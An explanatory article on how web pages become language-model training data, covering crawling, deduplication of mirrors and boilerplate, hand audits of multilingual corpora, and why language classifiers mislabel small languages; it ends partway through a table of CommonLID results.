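# Mirror sites, repeated boilerplate and mislabelled languages in web training data

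## How web pages become training text, and where copies come from

Web training data is text from public web pages that developers use to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. During training, software goes through a corpus, a very large collection of documents, and adjusts the model to predict each piece of text from the text before it. These corpora hold billions of documents, too many to choose by hand, so programs gather, clean and sort them. The same text often enters a corpus many times because much of the web consists of copies, and some documents are labelled with the wrong language.

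Developers measure a corpus in tokens, the units into which a program called a tokenizer splits text before training. A token can be a whole common word or a fragment of a rare one, so the count depends on the tokenizer as well as the text. In *From Zero to Hero*, Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues (2026) counted 3.3 billion tokens in a collection of Armenian news using the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 4 model, but 1.15 billion using one they had trained on Armenian. Gemma's tokenizer splits an Armenian word into 4.15 tokens on average, compared with 1.48 for theirs.

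Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a small Californian nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives them away. Its crawler is a program that follows links and saves what it finds. About once a month, Common Crawl publishes a snapshot of the pages the crawler has fetched over a couple of weeks. The October 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion pages. The archive is a sample of the web, because the crawler takes only some pages from each site. Baack interviewed the organisation's director and main crawl engineer in 2023 for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, and Common Crawl's staff rejected the popular description of the archive as a copy of the internet. The number of pages taken from a site depends mainly on its harmonic centrality, a score that rises with the number of links to it from other sites and gives direct links more weight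 than indirect ones. Wikipedia always scores high, and sites like it appear in snapshot after snapshot.

### One page, from crawl to training mix

Suppose a French regional newspaper puts an article about a flood on its site. The crawler fetches the page's HTML, the code a browser uses to display it. The HTML contains the article, but also a menu, a cookie notice, a dozen links to other stories and a copyright line. An extraction program such as Trafilatura or Resiliparse tries to keep the article and drop the rest. Often nothing usable is left. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) processed 1.88 billion captures of German academic web pages and discarded 58% of them at this step, because extraction either failed or produced no more than 300 characters.

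A language classifier then labels the text, here as French, and gives a confidence score. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) started from almost 100 Common Crawl snapshots. About 40% of the documents had already been classified as English at a threshold of 0.65, and *FineWeb2* sorted the other 60% into more than a thousand languages.

Filters discard pages that look unfit for training. Some use simple rules about how often words repeat within a document or how many lines end in a punctuation mark. Others are classifiers. Developers train these on text they regard as good, such as Wikipedia, and keep the pages that resemble it closely enough.

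The flood article may pass all this and still be removed, because a sister paper ran the same text. Deduplication looks for copies and normally keeps one document from each group. The method that needs the least computation creates a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole text, and treats documents with the same hash as identical. MinHash, which estimates how many short word sequences two documents share, catches copies with small differences. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open language model, describes both steps and a third that removes repeated boilerplate from documents.

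Developers draw the training mix from the documents that remain, and they rarely sample them evenly. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an English corpus from the Chinese company Meituan, scores each document as 0.6 times its quality plus 0.4 times its diversity, then samples high scorers more often. A document's diversity is lower if it belongs to a crowded group of similar texts. Developers also set the share of each source. For their Armenian model, Arakelyan and colleagues used 69% Armenian news, 6% maths and science problems, 20% English web text and 5% code.

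The order of the steps varies. Teams typically deduplicate last, because it takes a lot of computation and filtering leaves fewer documents to compare. Penedo and colleagues deduplicated before filtering so that they could see directly how each candidate filter changed the final corpus. They also compared documents only with others that had the same language label. A wrong label can therefore put a text into the wrong language's data and prevent it from being compared with near-identical copies that were labelled correctly.

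### The main corpora

A few corpora come up again and again in research on web data.

- C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is Google's English corpus from a single Common Crawl snapshot, with 365 million documents and 154 billion tokens.
- mC4 is its multilingual counterpart, far larger: the English part alone has 3.9 billion documents and 2.7 trillion tokens.
- OSCAR is also multilingual and its makers filtered it lightly; its English part has 432 million documents and 476 billion tokens.
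- FineWeb is an English corpus whose processing steps became the starting point for FineWeb2. FineWeb-Edu is a narrower selection of educational pages from it.
- FineWeb2 covers the other languages, with 5 billion documents in 20 terabytes.
- HPLT is multilingual and, in version 3.0, adds pages from the Internet Archive to those from Common Crawl.
- DCLM is an English corpus whose makers relied on one quality classifier, which they trained on carefully chosen reference text.

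The sizes of C4, mC4 and OSCAR come from *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), which used the same tools to search ten corpora and count their contents. A token in its counts is roughly a word.

### How many documents go out as copies

Li and colleagues report how many English documents remained after each step, using snapshots from 2013 to 2024. Removing exact copies alone cut the collection from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

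| Step | Documents left (billions) | Share kept at this step |
|---|---|---|
| English text after extraction | 184.9 | |
| Exact copies removed by hash | 41.4 | 22% |
| Spam and adult sites blocked | 39.1 | 94% |
| Rules | 34.2 | 87% |
| Quality model | 23.2 | 68% |
| Near-duplicates removed by MinHash | 7.97 | 34% |
| Documents with nearly the same meaning removed | 6.42 | 81% |

Of the 178 billion documents removed, about 160 billion, or nine in ten, were removed as some kind of copy. That share partly reflects the order of the steps. Exact deduplication ran first, so a junk page with fifty captures counts as forty-nine duplicates and one quality failure. The filter settings also matter considerably, since with the usual thresholds the rules would have let through 12.7 billion documents instead of 34.2 billion.

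### Where the copies come from

What can detect a copy depends on how much wording it shares with the original, and the sources of duplication differ widely in this.

Most exact copies are probably the same page crawled on different dates. In 2023 Common Crawl's engineer told Baack that around half of the addresses in each monthly crawl had been in an earlier one. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.7 billion new addresses among 2.14 billion pages, so about two-thirds of that snapshot came from addresses the crawler had visited before. Common Crawl (2026) explained in July that the crawler returns less and less often to pages that seldom change. Without this schedule, the share of repeat visits would be higher.

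In the Olmo 3 data, exact copies within single snapshots made up 24% of the documents that had passed the filters. Li and colleagues removed 78% across twelve years, which suggests that repetition between snapshots is the larger source of copies, though the comparison is rough because the two teams deduplicated at different stages. The German academic collection is consistent with this. It consists of 26 crawls of much the same sites between 2012 and 2025, and Idahl and colleagues cut its 786 million extracted texts by 86%, to 111 million distinct ones.

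The result also depends on what one hashes. Common Crawl's statistics show hardly any identical content between monthly crawls, but its index stores a digest of the raw HTML, according to *Pages versus URLs, and uniqueness of WAT file entries*, a thread on its mailing list. A new advertisement or date stamp in the code is enough to change that digest. Idahl and colleagues hashed the text after extraction, which removes much of this clutter. If the article itself changed between visits, even by a corrected typo, the hashes still differ, and only a fuzzier method such as MinHash can link the two versions. Li and colleagues found that some captures of the same page differed too much even for that.

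Mirror sites carry the same text at a different address, and Wikipedia is often copied this way. *TWikiL* (2022), a paper on links from Twitter to Wikipedia, describes an early study by Ardi and Heidemann, who found 40 sites with 136,000 pages of text from Wikipedia; 86% of the sites copied it for profit. Alshomary, Völske and colleagues (2018), in *Wikipedia Text Reuse*, also looked for shorter borrowings and found 1.6 million cases of Wikipedia text on other sites in a sample of Common Crawl. This figure counts cases of reuse, not mirrors. A true mirror shares nearly all its wording with the original. Hashing finds it if extraction removes the mirror's own header and footer, and MinHash usually finds it if some of that text remains.

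Reprints of a syndicated article can share much less wording than other web copies. Sketch Engine's *How to build a linguistically valuable corpus from the web*, a guide from a company that makes corpora for linguists, gives the example of a media group that posts one article on all its sites, sometimes in a shorter or longer version. To catch such reprints, Arakelyan and colleagues divided the number of five-word sequences found in both of two articles by the number found in either, and aimed to detect pairs scoring about 0.72 or higher. They argue that the standard threshold of 0.8 misses most true reprints. Exact matching and MinHash together removed 22% of their Armenian articles. Boilerplate can explain little of that, since their crawler stored only titles and article bodies, not whole pages.

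Templated pages share the same basic text but have different values inserted into it. Li and colleagues give the example of tax calculators with one page per jurisdiction and salary calculators with one page per state. The largest groups contained hundreds of thousands of documents. MinHash missed many of these pages because the inserted values broke up the word sequences, so the team compared documents using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. C4 contains no exact duplicates, but Elazar and colleagues found clusters of pages in it from a reverse phone lookup site, each for a different number. They noticed the clusters because improbably many documents had exactly the same length.

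Boilerplate can repeat across pages that are otherwise unrelated. A line from blog software that begins "You can follow any responses to this entry" is among the ten most frequent ten-word sequences in C4. Two blog posts can share this line and nothing else, so a method that compares whole documents will correctly treat them as different. Finding the line requires a search for repeated passages. Sometimes, though, extraction keeps only the boilerplate from a page. In OSCAR, a message telling visitors to register before they log in occurs as a complete document 1.8 million times, and a simple hash is enough to find those copies.

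Translated copies keep the content of a page but change its wording. Sketch Engine counts machine-translated pages as spam. For example, Arakelyan and colleagues used software to translate 373,000 maths and science problems from English into Armenian, masking the numbers and formulas beforehand and restoring them afterwards. The two versions of a problem share digits and symbols, but not words or an alphabet. Comparing word sequences cannot match them, and a pipeline that deduplicates each language separately never compares them.

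## What people found when they read multilingual web corpora

Software can count the copies in a corpus, but people have to read it to find out whether the text is usable and in the right language. Until 2021, the makers of multilingual datasets seldom read the text in smaller languages. They usually judged a dataset by training a model on it and testing the model in a few languages, often large or European ones.

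### The 2021 audit

Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, checked five datasets by hand with 51 volunteers, who between them knew about 70 languages well. Two of the datasets, mC4 and OSCAR, contain ordinary text sorted by language. The other three, CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix, are parallel corpora, which pair each sentence with what should be its translation. Developers use them to train translation software. The volunteers read 205 samples, each made up of 100 random lines from one language in one dataset, or all the lines if there were fewer. A line could be as short as one word or as long as a short paragraph. The team chose the smallest languages in every dataset and added others for which it had found speakers.

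One volunteer read each line and gave it a code:

- correct: a natural sentence or fragment in the right language and, in a parallel corpus, with an adequate translation
- short phrase: correct, but only a word or a few words long
- boilerplate: correct, but formulaic, automatically generated or otherwise of little use
- wrong translation (parallel corpora only)
- wrong language
- not language: broken characters, for example, or a name and nothing else

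Short phrases and boilerplate count as correct in the totals. The team also told the volunteers to be forgiving, because it wanted an upper bound on quality.

Even so, 87 of the 205 samples were less than half correct, and 15 did not contain a single correct line.

| Dataset | Samples | Correct, macro-average | Correct, micro-average | Samples under 50% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 |
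| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 |

The 15 failures vary widely in importance. Seven are OSCAR corpora with fewer than 100 lines each and 207 in total, so a developer who used them by mistake would hardly notice. Another seven are in CCAligned, and one, Arabic in Latin letters, has 5.6 million sentence pairs. The volunteers judged that 96% of its sample was not language.

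About two-thirds of the sentence pairs in WikiMatrix were in the right languages but were not translations of each other. In one pair, the English sentence said Boris Johnson was prime minister of the UK, while the Dutch sentence said Mark Rutte was prime minister of the Netherlands.

In mC4, on average, 16% of lines were in the wrong language and 11% were not language. Much of the Shona corpus was actually Kinyarwanda, and much of the Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. Sometimes a whole corpus was mislabelled. In JW300, a parallel dataset from the Jehovah's Witnesses website, 48 of the 417 language codes stand for sign languages, but the text under them is in English, Spanish or another widely used written language, probably because the pages included sign-language videos.

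Kreutzer and colleagues tried to clean the worst CCAligned corpora by running a stronger language classifier over them. For Lingala, this raised the share of text in the right language from 8% to 80%, but it cut the corpus from 22,000 sentences to 3,000 and discarded half of the good sentences.

### Why a good average can hide bad corpora

The two averages in the table weight languages differently. The macro-average is the sum of the languages' percentages divided by the number of languages, so every language counts equally. The micro-average weights each language by its number of sentences, so it estimates the chance that a sentence drawn at random from all the audited languages is correct.

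In mC4, English has 3.08 billion sentences, and 94% of its sample was correct. Shona has 326,000 sentences, and 37% of its sample was correct. The macro-average of the two is 65%, but the micro-average is 94% because there are more than 9,000 English sentences for every Shona one. The micro-average would round to 94% even if all the Shona text were noise.

That is how mC4 as a whole can be 93% correct by size while nine of its 48 samples are mostly bad. Four of the nine are samples of languages such as Japanese and Russian written in Latin letters. But even the Marathi corpus, with 7.8 million sentences, was only 40% correct. A developer who tests the dataset on English, German and French will see quality close to the micro-average and have no reason to suspect that the Marathi is worse.

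OSCAR's macro-average of 87% correct lines is probably too high. Kreutzer and colleagues say their macro-averages weight languages equally, but this figure matches the share of correct lines among all 3,517 that the volunteers read. Pooling the lines gives more weight to languages with larger samples, and almost half of the OSCAR samples had fewer than 100 lines. Averaging the percentages of the 51 languages gives about 77%. The problem hardly affects mC4 because nearly every sample had about 100 lines.

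Larger corpora were generally better. The rank correlation between size and quality, which is 1 when the two orderings are identical, was 0.66 for mC4 and 0.37 for OSCAR. There is also some evidence that quality affects the models trained on the data. For 21 languages, Kreutzer and colleagues compared their results with the scores of a translation model trained on CCAligned, WikiMatrix and similar data. The scores had a correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct text, 0.66 with the amount of data and 0.73 with the product of the two, which is the expected number of good sentences. With only 21 languages, the difference between 0.66 and 0.73 is too small to be reliable.

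### What a hundred lines can tell

If a share p of a corpus is correct, the share in a random sample of n lines has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of samples land within two standard errors of the true value. For 100 lines, that is a margin of 10 percentage points either way when half the corpus is correct, and 6 points when 90% is. Two samples of that size near 50% must differ by about 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The audit therefore shows a clear difference between mC4's Luxembourgish (17% correct) and its Ukrainian (95%), but not whether Javanese (53%) is better than Zulu (51%).

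The formula doesn't work for a sample with nothing correct in it, because it gives an error of zero, but the probability can be calculated directly. If 3% of a corpus were good, the chance of drawing 100 bad lines in a row would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. So the Arabic corpus in Latin letters could plausibly contain 3% good text, which would be nearly 170,000 sentence pairs. The seven tiny OSCAR corpora have no sampling error, because the volunteers read everything in them.

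For mC4, the macro-average is more precise than any one sample, with a margin of error of at most about 1.5 points, because errors in the 48 samples partly cancel out. The micro-average is less precise. English accounts for 55% of the sentences in the audited languages, so more than half of the 93% depends on about 100 English lines. Neither average is an estimate for the complete dataset, because the team did not choose the languages at random.

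Readers also make mistakes, especially in languages they do not know. To measure this, Kreutzer and colleagues had non-speakers repeat some of the speakers' work. The non-speakers used dictionaries, searched the web for the sentence, and looked for clues such as a language code in the page's address. Readers can spot some errors without knowing the language, such as when a sentence and its supposed translation contain different numbers. Reading 100 lines took from two minutes to two hours.

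On ten CCAligned languages, non-speakers agreed with speakers 79% of the time about whether a pair was correct. Agreement was highest on Bambara (96%) and Javanese (92%), where only about one pair in twenty was good. It was lowest on Turkish (64%), where 45% of the sample was correct and non-speakers had to tell good translations from bad ones. When they had to choose the exact code, agreement fell as low as 41%, for Yoruba.

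For OSCAR, agreement on the exact code was 98%, but almost every line was correct in four of the six languages tested, so someone who marked everything correct would have scored nearly as well in those four. The results still support the team's main practical claim, that an outsider can spot a mostly junk corpus in an hour, but they do not show that an outsider can grade a mediocre one.

The audit had no code for text that is in the right language but unnatural, and it did not estimate how much text came from machine translation. It also did not measure how often text repeats, because the team removed duplicate sentences from mC4 before the volunteers read it.

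### Checks on newer corpora

In *GlotCC*, Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024) present a corpus with text under 1,275 language labels and an audit that covers far more languages than the 2021 audit. They picked 653 languages at random, took up to 20 pages from each and checked only whether each page was in its labelled language. On average, 93% of the text was in the right language, and the median was 100%.

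The audits of GlotCC and mC4 were too different for the gap between 93% and 72% to show that small corpora have improved by 21 points. The GlotCC team audited its own corpus, mostly without speakers of the languages, and left out the languages it could not determine. Kreutzer and colleagues also marked down broken text and stray names, which a question about the language of a whole page may not catch. A perfect score on a sample of 20 pages is also compatible with up to 14% of the pages being wrong. However, half of GlotCC's labels have 14 documents or fewer, and the team could read all of those. The audit is still good evidence that most of GlotCC's labels are right.

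The European HPLT project had speakers read whole documents or long extracts. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 22 languages in the project's second release, based on 600 documents for Russian and 200 for each of the others. Speakers marked documents that were pornographic, unnatural or in the wrong language. "Unnatural" covered keyword lists for search engines, pages that were mostly boilerplate and similar text. Pornography made up 2% or less of the documents in every language except Turkish (6%). Wrong labels were almost as rare, except in Asturian (31%), Scottish Gaelic (11%) and Norwegian Nynorsk (7%). Unnatural text was more common, averaging around 10%.

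The team took equal numbers of documents from older and newer crawls by Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. Documents from the newer Common Crawl snapshots were about half as likely to be unnatural as the rest. The team suggests this is because in 2017 Common Crawl began ranking sites by harmonic centrality, which helps it avoid spam.

For the third release, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025, *HPLT 3.0*) had speakers of 23 languages read between 50 and 1,000 documents each. They added a category called artifacts, for things such as leftover menus and truncated text. The table compares some of the languages both teams checked. Ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

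| Language | Wrong language, v2 | Wrong language, 3.0 | Unnatural, v2 | Unnatural, 3.0 | Artifacts, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asturian | 25–38% | 19–31% | 22–35% | 2–8% | 2–9% |
| Catalan | 1% | 0–2% | 9–19% | 0–1% | 0–3% |
| Chinese | 1% | 0–2% | 18–31% | 2–8% | 0–5% |
| Czech | 0% | 0–1% | 4–13% | 24–30% | 4–7% |
| English | 0% | 0–1% | 8–18% | 0–5% | 29–43% |
| Iranian Persian | 1% | 1–4% | 18–31% | 8–15% | 35–45% |

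The figures for unnatural text cannot show a trend between HPLT version 2 and version 3.0. Czech appears to have become much worse, but two people read the Czech documents for version 3.0, and one judged 34% unnatural while the other judged 1% unnatural. The interval of 24–30% accounts only for sampling error, and this disagreement is many times larger. English and Persian seem to have improved, but some of the text counted as unnatural in version 2 may now be counted under artifacts.

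People agree more easily about which language a text is in. The table shows little change in language errors because most of these languages had almost none to begin with. The project gave its classifier extra Asturian training text for version 3.0, but the two intervals overlap, so the improvement is uncertain. The worst result in version 3.0 was for Bosnian. Between 66% and 75% of the documents labelled Bosnian were in another language, mostly Serbian. Bosnian is not in the table because nobody had checked it in version 2.

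### Small languages up close

HPLT could check only the languages it had readers for, and those languages tend to have plenty of text. The results from audits of single languages are less reassuring.

In *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, Signoroni and Rychlý (2026) applied Kreutzer and colleagues' codes to Lombard, which about 3.5 million people speak in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. A native speaker read 100 examples from each corpus. In HPLT 3.0, only 12% were usable, and 87% were either in the wrong language, often Romansh, Ladin or Piedmontese, or not language at all. Glot500, which covers several hundred languages, had the highest usable share of the monolingual web corpora, at 45%. In NLLB, a large parallel dataset with 8.7 million Lombard–English pairs, 99 of the 100 pairs read were useless.

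Signoroni and Rychlý checked 100 examples from the Lombard part of CulturaX, a cleaned combination of mC4 and OSCAR. None was in the wrong language, but 93% were boilerplate, nearly all of it short Wikipedia articles about towns and stations that a bot had generated from templates. They accepted the first article from each template and marked the later ones as boilerplate, so only 7% of the sample counted as usable. Under the 2021 rules, which count boilerplate as correct, the same examples would score 100%.

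Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *MC²*, checked the part of CulturaX labelled as Uyghur, a Turkic language of western China. It came from only 654 websites, so they looked at every site and labelled its text accordingly. They found that 16% of the data was really Kazakh or Arabic, which use similar scripts. When they checked OSCAR in the same way, the figure was 33%. Because the same team used the same method on both, this comparison is fairer than most, and it suggests that a smaller share of the Uyghur data was mislabelled in CulturaX than in OSCAR. However, 42 of the 100 Tibetan pages that the team sampled from CulturaX still had a header or footer in the text.

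FineWeb2 also shows evidence of improvement. Penedo and colleagues compiled lists of words that are common in one language and rare in others. In about a third of some 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the documents contained no words from their language's list. The team used the lists to filter those languages, but kept documents whose web address pointed to the right language. In a manual check of three languages, the share of correctly labelled text rose by almost 30% in the best case. Three languages are too few to show how well the filtering worked for the several hundred others.

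For a medium-sized language, wrong labels may not be the main problem. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) studied the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2. They gave an AI agent tools for counting and searching documents, let it read up to 300, and asked it to find systematic defects without telling it what to expect. A native speaker then labelled samples of what the agent had found, mixed with random documents, without knowing which were which.

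All three runs of the agent found the same content farm, a network of machine-generated pages on free web hosting. It accounts for 1.4 million documents, or 5.3% of the corpus, and contains 12% of all the words because its pages are long. In one snapshot from 2023, it made up 39% of the Slovak documents. The native speaker reviewed 19 pages from the farm and judged 74% of them defective, compared with 8% of 25 random documents. Documents labelled Slovak that the agent reported as Czech made up only 0.12% of the corpus, and the speaker found a defect in only about half of those reviewed.

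The model confirmed more problems, at less than half the cost, when the team gave it 300 documents chosen by a fixed rule than when it worked as an agent. The agent's advantage was that it measured how common each problem was in the whole corpus and wrote a test for it. The tests run on all 26.5 million documents in less than a second, so others can reuse them on later versions of the corpus, whereas an audit of 100 lines has to start again each time.

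The newer audits show no sign of a serious labelling problem in large languages, but there was hardly one in 2021 either, when 1% of the English lines in mC4 were in the wrong language. Small languages with a large relative, such as Asturian, Lombard or Bosnian, are still poorly labelled in some recent corpora.

### The right language, but mostly the Bible and Wikipedia

A corpus with correct language labels can still contain a very narrow range of text. Penedo and colleagues inspected more than 500 of FineWeb2's languages by hand, then sorted the most common websites in each language's corpus by type. In 1,320 of FineWeb2's 1,868 language-script combinations, or about 70%, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

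Like a macro-average, this figure counts every combination equally, and 642 of them have 100 documents or fewer. It therefore reflects the range of languages in FineWeb2 far more than the bulk of its text. Similarly, in GlotCC, religious sites supply 44% of the documents in languages with 10 to 99 documents, but no more than 0.05% in languages with 10,000 or more.

In HPLT's second release, religious sites account for 99% of the documents in Dyula, 96% in Fon and 95% in Bemba, all African languages. Burchell and colleagues warn that models trained on such corpora could be biased towards religious writing. Wikipedia accounts for 90% of the documents in Santali, which is spoken mainly in India, and 80% in Ligurian, from north-western Italy.

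Part of the Wikipedia share came from copies. Version 2 of HPLT removed near-duplicates only within each crawl, so an article could enter the corpus again with every new crawl. In that version, Wikipedia supplied at least a quarter of the documents in more than 20 languages. Version 3.0 removed near-duplicates across all crawls for every language except English, Russian and Chinese, and the number of languages with such a large Wikipedia share fell to seven. Oepen and colleagues attribute the drop to the change in deduplication. The change did not solve the problem of religious text, which still makes up more than half of the documents in as many as 25 languages.

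For many languages, there is little online to collect besides religious text. Penedo and colleagues also point to the language classifier, whose training text comes from the same narrow range of sources. Often the only clean text available for a language is a translation of the Bible. A classifier trained almost entirely on scripture may fail to recognise a football report or a recipe in the same language, which would make the corpus even more religious than the web it came from.

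## Why pages get the wrong language label

A language classifier has to process every page in a crawl, so developers choose fast, cheap ones. Penedo and colleagues ruled out transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, because running one over the whole of Common Crawl would take too long and cost too much. The main corpora rely on much simpler classifiers. Google labelled mC4 with its own CLD3, which has labels for 107 languages. FineWeb2 used GlotLID, which has about 1,900 labels, and HPLT used OpenLID, which has about 200. GlotLID and OpenLID both follow a design called fastText and differ mainly in their training text and their lists of languages.

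### From letters to a label

These programs do not analyse grammar or meaning. A fastText classifier works in four steps:

1. It cuts the text into character n-grams, which are short overlapping runs of letters. The three-letter runs in "essay" are "ess", "ssa" and "say". It also uses whole words.
2. It looks up a list of numbers for each n-gram and word, then averages the lists. The average stands for the whole text.
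3. It multiplies this average by a separate set of weights for each language, which gives every label a score.
4. It converts the scores into confidences that add up to 1, and the label with the highest confidence wins.

The numbers and weights come from training on text whose language the developers already know. CLD3 also starts from n-grams, but it adds counts of the characters from each script and passes everything through a small neural network before scoring.

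The last step uses a formula called softmax:

confidence in a label = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all labels

For example, if Croatian scores 5, Bosnian 3 and Slovene 1, and there are no other labels, the confidences are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Scores of −4, −6 and −8 would give the same confidences, because only the differences between scores matter. A text that fits every label badly can therefore get a high confidence if it fits one less badly than the rest.

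### Languages that have no label

The classifier always chooses from its own list of languages, so it gives text in any other language the wrong label, often that of a related language or one with the same script. Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, describe a large crawl at Google in which most of the "Uyghur" text was Kazakh or Kyrgyz in Arabic script. Their classifier had labels for both languages but had been trained on them only in Cyrillic. The same gap in training data probably explains much of the Kazakh that Zhang and colleagues found in the Uyghur parts of OSCAR and CulturaX.

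A missing label explains the poor Bosnian data in HPLT 3.0. Serbs write in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, but the version of OpenLID that the project used had a label only for Serbian in Cyrillic. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenLID-v3* that half of the corpus labelled Bosnian was Serbian in Latin script.

Language identifiers also assign languages to computer code, wrongly decoded characters and other text that is not in any language. Such text tends to collect under a few languages, which Fedorova and colleagues call trash bins. Ligurian was one of these in HPLT 3.0. GlotLID reduces the problem by using extra labels for common kinds of noise and for scripts it does not support.

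Adding labels for more languages helps with pages that would otherwise get a related language's label because their own is missing, but each new label for a rare language can also be wrongly applied to pages in common languages.

### Why 99.99% is not enough

Suppose a crawl contains 3 billion pages, of which 10,000 are in a particular rare language. A classifier finds 95% of those pages, a share known as its recall. It also gives the label to 0.006% of the pages in other languages, which is its false positive rate. The result is:

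- correct pages: 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500
- wrong pages: 2,999,990,000 × 0.00006 ≈ 180,000
- precision, the share of labelled pages that are correct: 9,500 / 189,500 ≈ 5%

These numbers are illustrative but plausible. A recent Common Crawl snapshot is not much smaller, and *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) reports an average false positive rate of 0.006% for GlotLID in a test on 1,351 languages. Much of the test text was cleaner than ordinary web pages, so the rate on a real crawl could well be higher.

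Caswell and colleagues give the general formula. If a language makes up a share x of the crawl, and the classifier has recall r and false positive rate f, then

precision = xr / (xr + (1 − x)f)

In one example, 10,000 pages out of 100 billion are in the target language. A language classifier with 99% recall and a false positive rate of 0.01% would produce a corpus with less than 0.1% of its pages in that language.

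The same error rates are harmless for a common language. If the language in the first example had 30 million pages instead of 10,000, precision would be above 99%. With only 10,000 pages, the false positive rate would have to be 19 times lower for precision to reach even 50%.

This problem doesn't show up in ordinary tests because they contain similar amounts of text in every language. In a test with 1,000 languages and 100 lines in each, the classifier from the first example would label 95 of the rare language's lines correctly and give the same label to about six lines from other languages, for a precision of 94%.

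Researchers usually report F1, which combines precision P and recall R into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The same classifier would have an F1 of about 95% in the balanced test and under 10% on the crawl. For this reason, Caswell and colleagues recommend reporting recall and the false positive rate instead.

Their 224-language classifier had a median F1 of 96.8% on test data. They then ran it over about 100 billion web documents and asked speakers of each language, or of a close relative, to check samples from 17 of the resulting corpora. The median precision was 5.5%, which is close to the 5% in the example above only by coincidence. Most of the 17 languages had little text online. Divehi, the language of the Maldives, reached 98.8% because no other language uses its script.

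### Close relatives

An average false positive rate doesn't show which languages the mislabelled pages are actually in, and most of them can come from a single related language with a lot of text online. For example, Nigerian Pidgin shares so many words with English that classifiers often confuse the two, and the web has vastly more English.

Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian are harder still, because their speakers mostly understand one another. Fedorova and colleagues tested the latest version of OpenLID on 2,600 sentences from parliamentary debates, using each speaker's country to determine the correct label. Only 12% of the sentences it labelled Bosnian came from Bosnian speakers. This is partly the base-rate problem again, because just 153 of the test sentences were Bosnian.

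People can often recognise Serbian from its spelling. "Milk", for example, is usually "mleko" in Serbian and "mlijeko" in Bosnian and Croatian. The classifiers often missed this clue when the rest of the sentence used words that Bosnian and Serbian share but Croatian does not. However, the team judged about a fifth of the errors it examined to be completely ambiguous, so some of these mistakes are due more to the test than to the classifiers.

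### Misleading text

Some pages are labelled as a language unrelated to their own. Half of the Oromo corpus in the Google crawl consisted of English sentences that contained the word "essay" at least three times. The letter sequences "ess", "essa" and "sa" are among the most common in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya. Most of the text labelled Chechen was Russian with a space between every two letters, which breaks up the sequences that normally identify Russian. The text labelled Cherokee included English in which people had replaced Latin letters with similar-looking Cherokee characters for decoration.

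Such text is rare, but a small language has so few real pages that there can still be more junk than real text. Caswell and colleagues found that the type of junk tended to differ from one small language to another. For instance, text labelled as Varhadi included badly decoded PDFs, and text labelled as Ilocano included garbled JavaScript.

Short lines full of names are also hard to label correctly. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues report that GlotLID mislabelled a line of football tags naming Liverpool and Real Madrid as Banjar, a language of Borneo, and a Spanish listing for a Peugeot pepper mill as Finnish.

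Many pages also contain more than one language. FineWeb2 and HPLT give each document a single label, so if a Breton article has an English menu, either the menu goes into the Breton corpus or the article goes into the English one. A longer article makes the Breton label more likely, but the English menu still goes into the Breton corpus with it.

People make a similar mistake when they label pages by hand. For CommonLID, a collection of web text for testing classifiers, volunteers highlighted the parts of a page that were in their language. The phrase "Post a Comment" received five labels: Indonesian, Malayalam, Vietnamese, Swahili and English. Some volunteers probably selected the whole page, including the English buttons. All 16 lines that received four or more different labels were boilerplate.

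If a classifier is trained on text like this, it learns that English phrases are typical of Swahili or Vietnamese. Something similar may have happened with Dagbani, a language of Ghana with about a million speakers. Penedo and colleagues found that GlotLID had labelled 2 terabytes of text as Dagbani, though most of it was English and German. They traced a related fault in their own filter to the Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors had pasted in English articles to translate later. Since developers often train language classifiers on Wikipedia, the team suspects that these articles also caused the English pages to be mislabelled. A filter based on a cleaned copy of that Wikipedia removed more than 99% of the supposed Dagbani.

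The smallest languages have little text that isn't religious, which also distorts the tests, because developers often have to both train and test a classifier on the Bible. GlotLID has an F1 of 93.0 on Bible translations in 927 languages, but its training text for most of those languages was also the Bible. Franc, a classifier trained on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, scores 95.9 on that document and 61.3 on web text. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently measure meaningfully how well classifiers work on the very smallest languages.

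### A test on real web text

CommonLID is a test set meant to measure how accurately classifiers identify the language of crawled web text. More than 80 volunteers, most of them language-technology researchers, labelled text from Common Crawl and from MADLAD-400, another multilingual web corpus. The resulting set has 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties. The team then ran eight classifiers on it and on five older test sets, including FLORES+, a set of professionally translated sentences from Wikimedia sites.

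The table gives each classifier's average F1 on the languages it covers, with the number of those languages in brackets. Every language counts equally.

| Classifier | FLORES+ | CommonLID |
|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5 (204) | 68.6 (96) |
| fastText, version by Meta's translation team | 92.2 (182) | 72.6 (74) |
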